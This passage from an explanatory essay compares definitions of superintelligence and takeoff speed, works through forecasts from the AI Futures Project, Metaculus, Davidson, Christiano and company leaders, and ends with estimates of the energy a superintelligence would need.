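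| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the US, given three months and a large technology company's resources |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could do those jobs while leading the best human by twice as much as the best leads the median professional |

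The first two milestones also limit how much computing power the system may use. An Automated Coder may use only 5 per cent of the company's computing power, and a Superhuman AI Researcher may use only 1 per cent for directing research. A system that needed all of the company's computing power to match its staff would not qualify. Most verbal definitions of superintelligence don't mention the resources a system may use.

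"Twice as much" needs a scale, which was the difficulty with Chalmers's comparison between humans and mice. The AI Futures Project measures ability by how rare it is. It imagines an unlimited supply of researchers, for example from parallel Earths, and asks what share of them the AI would outperform. It then converts that share into standard deviations above the median, as if ability followed a bell curve.

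If the best researcher at a company is 3 standard deviations above the median, a level that about one researcher in 740 would reach, a Superintelligent AI Researcher must be another 6 above that, at 9 standard deviations. Only about one researcher in nine billion billion would be that good. Using standard deviations avoids a problem with the percentile scale in *Levels of AGI*, which can't measure how far an AI exceeds the best human. The definition is exact but hard to apply. Nobody has ever seen a researcher at 9 standard deviations, so it isn't clear how one would recognise an AI at that level.

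In the middle of the series, the test for TED-AI matches its description less closely. The loose description requires the system to match top experts, while the test requires it to automate 95 per cent of remote jobs. An employer can automate a job with a system that is about as good as the person who did it, and most people are not top experts in their field. A system could therefore pass the test while the best tax lawyers were still better at tax law. It could also be hopeless at the remaining 5 per cent of remote jobs, which might include the ones that matter most for science.

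### What changed in 2026

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, many readers thought it predicted that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 was only their most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster might give a milestone a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in each of the next six years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50 per cent.

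Headlines changed along with the forecasts. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, now expected autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence closer to 2034. In a clarification reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the group complained about articles implying it had been confident that a milestone would arrive in 2027.

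The dates then moved closer again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave three different medians for the same milestone:

| Forecaster | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by | 90 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
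| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three forecasters work together, use one definition and look at the same data, so the gap of over two years between their medians is a real disagreement. They differ even more about how late the date could be. Lifland's date for a 90 per cent chance is 40 years after Kokotajlo's.

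In November 2026 the group published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which focuses on two later milestones. Every author now thinks that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. Their estimates of the probability that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

The size of this change is easy to miss because the update and the August forecast cover different milestones. In August, Lifland gave even odds that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030. Three months later, he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, the harder milestone, would probably arrive by the end of 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also be an Automated Coder, so his date for an Automated Coder must have moved at least two years earlier. The definitions had stayed the same, so the change must have come from his beliefs about AI.

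Most of it came from METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI has sped up progress at the company to 1.7 times its earlier rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. Simple extrapolations of several recent trends put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When the group kept only the runs of its model that fit the new estimate, the median date was February 2027.

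All these forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much, though the same update calls for such a slowdown. If a forecaster thinks TED-AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and that there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown that delays it beyond then, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 per cent. A newspaper that reports the 50 per cent figure without the condition overstates the forecaster's overall estimate.

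### Doubts about the step to general ability

Tadepalli argues that METR's study provides no evidence about the step from automated AI research to TED-AI. He also thinks that AI is speeding up AI research by less than the AI Futures Project believes. In polls at Anthropic, staff reported working as much as 12 times faster with AI. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models, and he doubts that its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli estimates that this corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

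OpenAI's question resembles the group's definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather give up all of its human researchers than its AI. They differ slightly because OpenAI compared new AI with old AI rather than with no AI. Still, the answer of 40 per cent gives some idea of how far there was to go. Another advantage of defining a milestone by a choice somebody could face is that a company could repeat the survey every few months.

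Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. He uses "superintelligence" both for an AI that can fully automate AI research and for one that can do all digital tasks. He thinks the first would quickly lead to the second, so the two definitions give him similar dates. Tadepalli thinks the dates could be many years apart. A reader who knows only that both men have written about "superintelligence in 2027" might think they are giving odds on the same thing.

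Who has the shorter timelines can depend on the milestone. One forecaster who commented on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* said he expected an Automated Coder sooner than Lifland did, but TED-AI later.

### Forecasting platforms

Sentinel, a forecasting group, also revised its date in November 2026, moving its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW. That report and Croxton's article in Defense One share a headline saying that *superintelligent* AI may arrive "as soon as next year". If "superhuman AI" means something like a Superhuman AI Researcher, Sentinel's forecast is later than the AI Futures Project's. If it means TED-AI, the two groups may nearly agree, since a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 implies medians around that time.

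The forecasting platform Metaculus tries to prevent confusion over definitions with resolution criteria, which state in advance what has to happen for a question to close. Two of its questions, both from 2020, set different criteria. The one on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The one on "general AI" requires a system to pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, score highly on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

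A system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still not count as general AI on Metaculus, because that question also requires the ability to control a robot. Anyone who expects robots to lag behind chatbots by ten years should put its date about ten years after the date for Metaculus's other question, which has no robotics requirement, whatever they think about intelligence. Neither question requires a system to come up with a new scientific idea.

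A third question is how many months will pass between weakly general AI and superintelligence, where superintelligence means AI that can match or surpass the best humans in each field at any task humans could do in 2021. This definition is closer to TED-AI than to the AI Futures Project's ASI because it only requires AI to match the best humans.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a combined estimate from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold that gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030. If the questions behind such an estimate use different criteria, the combined date does not correspond to any single definition of AGI. It may still be a rough sign of which way opinion is moving.

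Economic definitions can give similar forecast dates even when their thresholds differ widely. The AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group objects that it is unclear how much revenue would count as AGI. But a threshold of $10 trillion would make the date only about 20 months earlier, because revenue growing at that rate increases tenfold in that time. The larger doubt is whether the growth will last, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

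### Dates from company leaders and sceptics

Company leaders rarely give any criteria with their forecasts. In 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence could emerge in "a few thousand days", a phrase that IBM's *AI superintelligence* credits with restarting the debate over how soon it will come. Counting from then, two thousand days would end in 2030 and five thousand in 2038. By July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Altman was already thinking about what comes after superintelligence, while Musk wrote, "We are in the Singularity."

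Anthropic has been more specific, predicting "powerful AI", Amodei's term for the country of geniuses, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one, with earlier milestones that people could check, would have been better. It restates the prediction in testable terms and concludes that it will probably not come true.

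| Speaker | Term | Definition given | Date | Can it be compared with others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2024 | Superintelligence | – | "A few thousand days" | No |
| Altman, 2026 | "Early versions of true superintelligence" | – | About 2028 | No, since an early version could be much weaker |
| Amodei, 2025 | – | "Broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 | Partly, but top experts may still be better |
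| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to work alone for weeks | Early 2027 | Yes, roughly with TED-AI |
| Hassabis, by April 2025 | AGI | – | Within five years | Not without his definition |
| Musk, 2024 | – | More intelligent than all humans combined | By 2030 | Only if there is a way to add up human intelligence |
| Patel, 2026 | Superintelligence | At least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Yes, with TED-AI |
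| Tadepalli, 2026 | Superintelligence | The same as TED-AI | Probably not in 2027 | Yes |
| Gopnik, 2024 | AGI | Denies that general intelligence exists | None | No |

Only three of the table's rows, those for Anthropic, Patel and Tadepalli, are about nearly the same thing, so the table's dates, which run from 2026 to never, show less disagreement than they seem to. Of the three, Anthropic is the most optimistic. Patel and Tadepalli don't contradict each other, since TED-AI could arrive in 2029. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project who gives TED-AI a 35 per cent chance of arriving before 2028 agrees with Tadepalli that it will probably come later, although they may disagree widely about how much later.

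Amodei's wording is easier to satisfy than it may seem, because a system can be better than "almost all humans" without beating the few people who are best at each task. A system that beat 99 per cent of people at 99 per cent of tasks would make his forecast true, and an ordinary person might never notice that it was not superintelligent. But it would fall short of Patel's definition in every field where a human expert was still better.

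### One forecaster, three dates

The invented forecast below shows how much the definition alone can change the date. As in the earlier example of systems A and B, a score of 100 matches the best human expert. The forecaster expects the best AI to gain the same number of points each year.

| Ability | Score at the end of 2026 | Gain per year | Reaches 100 | Reaches 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 200 | 100 | Already has | Already has |
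| Programming | 140 | 40 | Already has | Spring 2027 |
| Experimental science | 70 | 15 | End of 2028 | Spring 2032 |
| Managing people | 60 | 10 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |

If superintelligence means an average of at least 150, the forecaster's date is October 2027, because the average is 117.5 at the end of 2026 and rises by 41.25 a year. If it means that no human expert is better than AI at anything on the list, the date depends on AI's weakest ability and is the end of 2030. If AI must be far ahead in every ability, with at least 150 in each, the date is the end of 2035.

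Depending on the definition, a headline could truthfully say that this forecaster expects superintelligence next year or that she thinks it is nine years away, so her own views could look like a disagreement between two people. If she adds skilled manual work to the list, starting at 20 points and gaining 8 a year, the date for the second definition moves from 2030 to 2036.

The same news also moves the date by different amounts under each definition. Suppose she learns that AI is improving at mathematics twice as fast as she thought. Under the first definition, her date moves from October 2027 to June 2027. Under the other two it doesn't move, because mathematics wasn't the limiting skill. Tadepalli makes a similar complaint about the reaction to METR's study, which measured progress in AI research but led people to change their dates for everything. If she instead learns that AI is improving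 at managing people twice as fast as she thought, the first date moves about two weeks earlier, the second two years earlier, and the third more than three years earlier.

The dates would be much closer together if AI improved faster in every area. If every yearly gain were ten times larger, AI would meet the first definition in January 2027, the second in May and the third in November. For someone who expects progress that fast, the choice of definition makes little difference to the forecast date, though it may matter for other questions.

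## What do fast and slow takeoff mean?

The invented forecaster has three dates for superintelligence, one for each definition: October 2027, the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. She can truthfully say the takeoff will last three, five or eight years, depending on which two dates she takes as its start and end.

Takeoff speed also has to be measured against something. Most people use calendar time, but some use how much the world economy has grown or how much new technology has appeared, and AI can improve quickly while neither of these increases.

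### From human-level AI to superintelligence

In Bostrom's 2014 book, takeoff starts when AI reaches human level and ends when it becomes superintelligent. According to AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. These categories don't cover a takeoff that takes a few weeks. They roughly match how much people could do in the time. For example, a parliament could pass several laws about AI during a twenty-year takeoff but probably none during a three-day one.

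Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls both the start and the end of this definition "very slippery". She thinks people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a mild form of it, which makes their takeoffs look longer. Suppose two people expect AI to do most office work in 2027, match top experts in 2029 and be superintelligent in 2030. If one calls the 2027 system AGI and the other reserves the term for the 2029 system, the first expects a three-year takeoff and the second a one-year takeoff.

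Cotra prefers to measure takeoff speed by progress that people outside AI companies could see. She takes the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved things like batteries, materials and robots over the past 20 years. She asks how many years of progress at that pace the world would make in one calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work.

On the fast view, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. It then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself that quickly until machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else it runs on. The change is more gradual, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about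 human extinction expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will only make research modestly faster or stop it from slowing down.

### Doublings of the world economy

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year. The world economy now grows by about 3 per cent a year, at which rate it takes more than 20 years to double.

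The word "complete" means that the four-year period must end before the one-year period begins. Without this requirement, almost every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles is part of a four-year period in which output at least doubles, unless the economy shrinks in the other three years.

Christiano's test doesn't need a start or an end, because it depends only on which of two things happens first. Tom Davidson, in his *Takeoff speeds report* for the funder Open Philanthropy, restates it as the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. All five doublings since 1913 had ratios below 2, and the four between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3. A ratio above 4 may have occurred around the time people took up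 farming, so a fast takeoff in this sense would have at most one known precedent.

A reader who commented on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* described a simple case that lies almost exactly on the boundary between fast and slow takeoff. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100 to 300, which raises the total from 200 to 400. In the previous four years, AI output grew from 1.2 to 100, which raised the total from 101.2 to 200. That 98 per cent increase is just short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If AI output grew 2.5-fold every year, total output would almost triple in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be slow. If AI output quadrupled every year, total output would grow by only 50 per cent in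 those four years, and the takeoff would be fast.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a worse version of something, and a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as much impact as a good one. He thought history strongly supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If AI just short of AGI is like a chimpanzee, AI will be of little use until it reaches AGI. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, while engineers will try to make every version of AI useful.

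World output is a poor early warning of danger from AI. Davidson points out that economic signs may appear long after AI has acquired dangerous abilities. In his growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold until technology improves or people build more machines and buildings, because thinking cannot replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. Regulation could also keep very capable AI out of the economy for decades.

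### Why a slow takeoff may finish first

In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the LessWrong writer Raemon admits having long assumed that a slow takeoff takes more time than a fast one. Christiano used "slow" to mean smooth, and Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take *less* time on average than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, useful AI appears early and helps to build better AI, while in a sharp one, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Raemon worries that policymakers will hear "slow" and think they have plenty of time, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" or "soft" and "hard" instead.

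Scott Alexander made a related point in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. On a graph of AI capability over time, a slow takeoff is higher than a fast one at every point, because a fast takeoff is a long wait followed by a jump.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 to the claim that a slow takeoff means AI matters sooner. He called it disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large impact to come later. The claim is about takeoffs that reach superintelligence on the same date. If that date is 2040, for example, AI might transform the economy from 2034 in a slow takeoff but only from 2039 in a fast one. Yudkowsky's objection is about the dates people actually give. People who expect a slow takeoff might put the transformation in 2052 and superintelligence in 2060, while those who expect a fast takeoff might put both around 2040.

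One reader of Raemon's post replied that "fast" had always made sense to him because he took it to describe the slope of the curve. He suggested separate words for how steep a takeoff is (rapid or gradual) and when it begins (soon or late). Another reader wanted people to name the unit of time, as in "months-long takeoff". That would prevent confusion about calendar time, though they would still have to say which months they were counting.

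### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, sets the start of takeoff earlier than Bostrom does. He defines takeoff as the period from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He chose this period because he thinks the more important disagreement is about AI that is below human level but already has a huge impact.

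The definition weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so if 1 per cent of all pay was for writing emails, writing emails counts for 1 per cent. "Readily" means organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means there is enough computing power to run AI in place of everybody who does the task. At 20 per cent, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, since roughly half of the economy's annual output of about $100 trillion goes to labour.

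Davidson admits that 20 per cent is fairly arbitrary. AI could reach 5 per cent through a few isolated successes such as driving, and by 50 per cent it might already be transforming the world.

He estimated the length of the takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute needed to go from training AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks to training AI that can do all of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he found anything from one to eight orders plausible. The speed is the yearly growth in effective compute, which he expected to be about half an order of magnitude with human investment alone, so the takeoff would last 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years. Modelling the bottlenecks more carefully raised this to 12 years, and including AI's help with AI research cut it to 5. He then ran the model many times with different values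 for the uncertain inputs. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

If he counts only the tasks in AI software and hardware research, the median rises to 4.3 years. The simulation is the same, but the measured period starts earlier because AI can probably do a fifth of this research before it can do a fifth of all cognitive work.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's forum post on the main lessons of this research, gives evidence for both a small distance and a large one. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Making an AI model three times larger, with training data to match, takes about ten times the computing, or one order of magnitude rather than four. On the other hand, machines may have taken over more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks that people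 did in 1700, mostly in farming, without coming anywhere near general intelligence. AI might similarly get to 20 per cent through its special strengths, such as memory and never getting bored, and then take a long time over the rest, so jaggedness makes a takeoff longer on this definition.

Davidson also separates what AI can do from what people use it for. He expected about three years between AI that could automate 20 per cent of tasks and AI that could automate all of them. If AI does what people want, he expected its actual use to take about ten years to grow from 20 per cent of tasks to more than 95 per cent, partly because workers would resist it, firms would take their usual time to adopt it, and people would be cautious about letting AI run a government. But he thought that getting from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year unless humanity chose to go slower. Davidson's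 forecast for the length of takeoff is therefore about ten years, about three years or less than one, depending on which of these periods counts as takeoff.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let x be the quantity that grows, such as AI capability or world output, and let dx/dt be the speed at which it grows.

- Exponential growth: dx/dt = k·x, so x(t) = x₀·e^(k·t)
- Hyperbolic growth: dx/dt = k·x², so x(t) = x₀ / (1 − k·x₀·t)

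Here x₀ is the starting value, k is a constant and t is the time in years. Dividing each speed by x gives the growth rate. This is always k for exponential growth, but k·x for hyperbolic growth, where it rises as x rises.

With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1, both curves start out growing at 10 per cent a year.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
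| 8 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | Infinite |

After two years the curves differ by about 2 per cent, too little to tell them apart with the measurements available for AI. In year 10 the denominator of the hyperbolic fraction reaches zero and x becomes infinite, which is a true singularity, while the exponential curve always stays finite.

A growth rate can keep rising without producing a mathematical singularity, in which a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. The curve e^(t²), for example, grows at an ever higher rate but has a finite value at every date. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use "singularity" loosely for the result of any rapid takeoff, even if nothing becomes infinite.

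How fast takeoff would be depends on how AI feeds back into its own development. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and, with the help of robots, build more chip factories. A *software-only intelligence explosion* uses only the software loop and runs on existing chips. It could be the fastest kind because it requires no new factories.

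To see when this loop would accelerate, suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose also that each improvement is harder to find than the last. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. The loop therefore accelerates if r is greater than 1.

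- If r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into about 3.4 years, so growth is hyperbolic.
- If r = 1, every doubling takes a year, and growth is exponential.
- If r = 0.5, the doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 years, and the explosion fizzles out.

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. In this calculation, r would have to stay above 1 while the easy improvements ran out.

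Economic growth accelerated over a long period of history and then became steady. An Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth explains that for 10,000 years, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback loop ended in the late 19th century because people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. AI could restart the loop, since a richer economy could build more chips to run more AI workers. But *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* concludes that we have less reason to expect an explosion in the growth rate than people often suppose.

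Genewein and colleagues largely accept Thorstad's point, but answer that nobody knows when frictions will slow AI research, which AI has only begun to automate. A takeoff can also be very fast without lasting. If r = 2, the first ten doublings take about 3.3 years and make the software about a thousand times more efficient. Growth could stop there, without reaching a singularity, and still have produced superintelligence. Thorstad's objection rules out a fast takeoff only if the frictions begin early.

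Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3, rounded down), which is exponential growth. Two of the factors, better hardware and higher spending, multiply to 3.75, close to the fourfold annual growth in the computing used for the largest training runs. The researchers call the tenfold estimate conservative. If that rate holds until the end of the decade, effective compute will be a thousand times what it is now.

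This is a rate of growth, and the length of a takeoff also depends on how much growth it requires. At one order of magnitude a year, Davidson's best guess of four orders would take four years, and the range he finds plausible would take one to eight. The comparison is rough because Davidson measures the largest training run, while Genewein and colleagues measure all AI computing. Past results don't settle how much capability rises with effective compute. Scaling laws, which are formulas that relate the two, have predicted results well over limited ranges, but the simple ones sometimes fail. AI's scores on many tests have recently risen at an accelerating pace, but the tests then become too easy to measure further progress.

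### One history, several speeds

In this invented history, world output is 100 at the end of 2030.

| End of year | Cognitive tasks AI could automate | World output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 100 | 3% |
| 2031 | 30% | 108 | 8% |
| 2032 | 45% | 122 | 13% |
| 2033 | 65% | 150 | 23% |
| 2034 | 85% | 200 | 33% |
| 2035 | 100% | 290 | 45% |
| 2036 | 100% | 600 | 107% |

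AI becomes able to replace all of an AI company's programmers in the middle of 2033. On 1 December 2035, it matches human professionals at the last remaining cognitive task. It immediately rewrites its own software, and by 4 December it far exceeds humans at nearly everything. Employers adopt it more slowly, using AI for 20 per cent of cognitive tasks in 2033 and 95 per cent in 2043.

The table includes two more measures. Davidson also counts the years from 5 per cent economic growth to 20 per cent, the rate at which he expects people to struggle to keep up. The AI Futures Project forecasts the time from an Automated Coder to ASI.

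| Measure | Start | End | Clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Calendar | Three days, so fast |
| Christiano | – | – | World output | Slow |
| Davidson, capability | AI could automate 20% of tasks | AI could automate 100% | Calendar | Five years, longer than his median |
| Davidson, use | AI does 20% of tasks | AI does 95% | Calendar | Ten years |
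| Davidson, growth | Output grows 5% a year | Output grows 20% a year | Calendar | About two years |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | ASI | Calendar | About two and a half years |

Christiano would call this takeoff slow because output doubles between the end of 2030 and the end of 2034, and doesn't double within a single year until about 2036. Bostrom would call it fast because human-level AI becomes superintelligent in three days.

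Whether Bostrom would call a takeoff fast, moderate or slow also depends on what superintelligence means. Suppose the system of 4 December is far better than any individual but doesn't outperform tens of thousands of experts until December 2037. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, which requires outperforming that many experts, the takeoff lasts two years, and Bostrom would call it moderate.

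The two labels can also be reversed. Suppose AI reaches human level in 2030 and improves gradually until it becomes superintelligent in 2055. If governments keep AI out of the economy until 2056 and then lift the ban, causing output to double within a year, the takeoff is slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's.

### What people still disagree about

Even if everyone agreed to measure takeoff in calendar time, from November 2026 until Top-Expert-Dominating AI, they would still disagree about how long it will last, because they interpret the evidence on AI research differently.

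The most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central finding is that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues report that METR guesses AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If this means 80 per cent of one doubling, the factor for AI alone is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches their figure.

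Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

In 2023 Davidson estimated that automating 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up about 1.3 times, and automating 40 per cent about 1.8 times. He expected a speed-up in that range by the time AI could automate 20 per cent of tasks in the whole economy. METR's estimate is near the top of the range, so takeoff as Davidson defines it may be starting about now, unless AI has spread to research much earlier than to other work. By Christiano's definition takeoff has not started, since world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. Altman's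 statement that "the takeoff has started" could therefore be true by Davidson's definition but false by Christiano's.

People also disagree about whether the acceleration will continue. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz reports that METR has seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That doesn't show that r is above 1, because a bottleneck may appear only when AI does nearly all the work. If AI did 90 per cent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times faster.

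Suppose the distance to Top-Expert-Dominating AI is six years of progress at the old rate. Three ways of continuing from METR's estimate give very different takeoffs:

- If progress stays twice as fast, the takeoff lasts three years.
- If the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress, the takeoff lasts 1 + ½ + ¼ years, or 21 months.
- If the easy gains run out after a year and the pace returns to the old rate, the takeoff lasts five years.

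Even if the pace stays constant, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives a takeoff lasting from two years to more than four and a half.

Saying "twice as fast" also requires a scale of capability. METR's comparison uses an index that combines AI's results on many tests into one score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses an alternative, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make rapid progress there without any change in the loss.

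In August, Lifland and colleagues' favourite measure was how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, estimate how often the remainder doubles, and extrapolate. A speed-up of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5 as the remainder doubles. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. These measures can diverge, since AI could do most of the research but speed it up only a little if people still had to check every result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

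METR could still learn which of the three paths AI is on by repeating its assessment just after November 2027. It would find progress at about four times the old rate if the acceleration compounds, twice the old rate if the pace is steady, and the old rate if the easy gains have run out. In the first case, only about nine months of the takeoff would be left.

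## How much energy would a superintelligence need?

However fast AI research accelerates, it still needs electricity to run its chips, and some researchers think this need alone will keep superintelligence from arriving. Their estimates of the energy required depend partly on how efficiently a computer can do what a brain does and partly on which humans a superintelligence has to surpass.

A watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. Larger units are the kilowatt (kW, a thousand watts), megawatt (MW, a million), gigawatt (GW, a billion) and terawatt (TW, a trillion). New York State needs about 31 GW of electricity at peak demand, and humanity uses roughly 20 TW of energy in all forms.

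### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence would need far more power than civilisation can supply. They calculate the amount with what they call the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

- E_ASI is the power the superintelligence needs, in watts.
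- E_brain is the power of one human brain, which they put at 12 watts.
- f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same thinking. They use 2.7 × 10¹³, or 27 trillion.
- G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the system must match. They use 8 billion, the world's population.
- s is the margin by which the system must surpass those people. They use 3.

The product is about 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, roughly 45 million times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that superintelligence on current kinds of computer is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. They don't rule it out in principle, and suggest that machines made of organic molecules might one day be efficient enough.

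The definition of superintelligence determines G and s. Stiefel and Coggan require the system to surpass everyone alive because people make progress in groups. They base the margin on the chimpanzee's brain, which is about a third the size of a human's. They also calculate a case in which the system only has to surpass one person, so G is 1. The result is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, or 970 TW, which is still about 800 times what all the power stations in the United States can generate. Changing only the comparison class makes this result eight billion times smaller than the first.

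Other definitions would give different values of G and s. Patel requires only that AIs be as good as the best experts, so G and s would both be 1. Chalmers compares AI++ with a single person but requires a gap as large as the one between a human and a mouse. A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, so by the same reasoning s would be 1000.

A head count is also a poor measure of collective intelligence, since it includes babies and people who are asleep. Stiefel and Coggan say that ten people working together don't achieve ten times as much as one, but they still multiply by 8 billion because they have no better figure.

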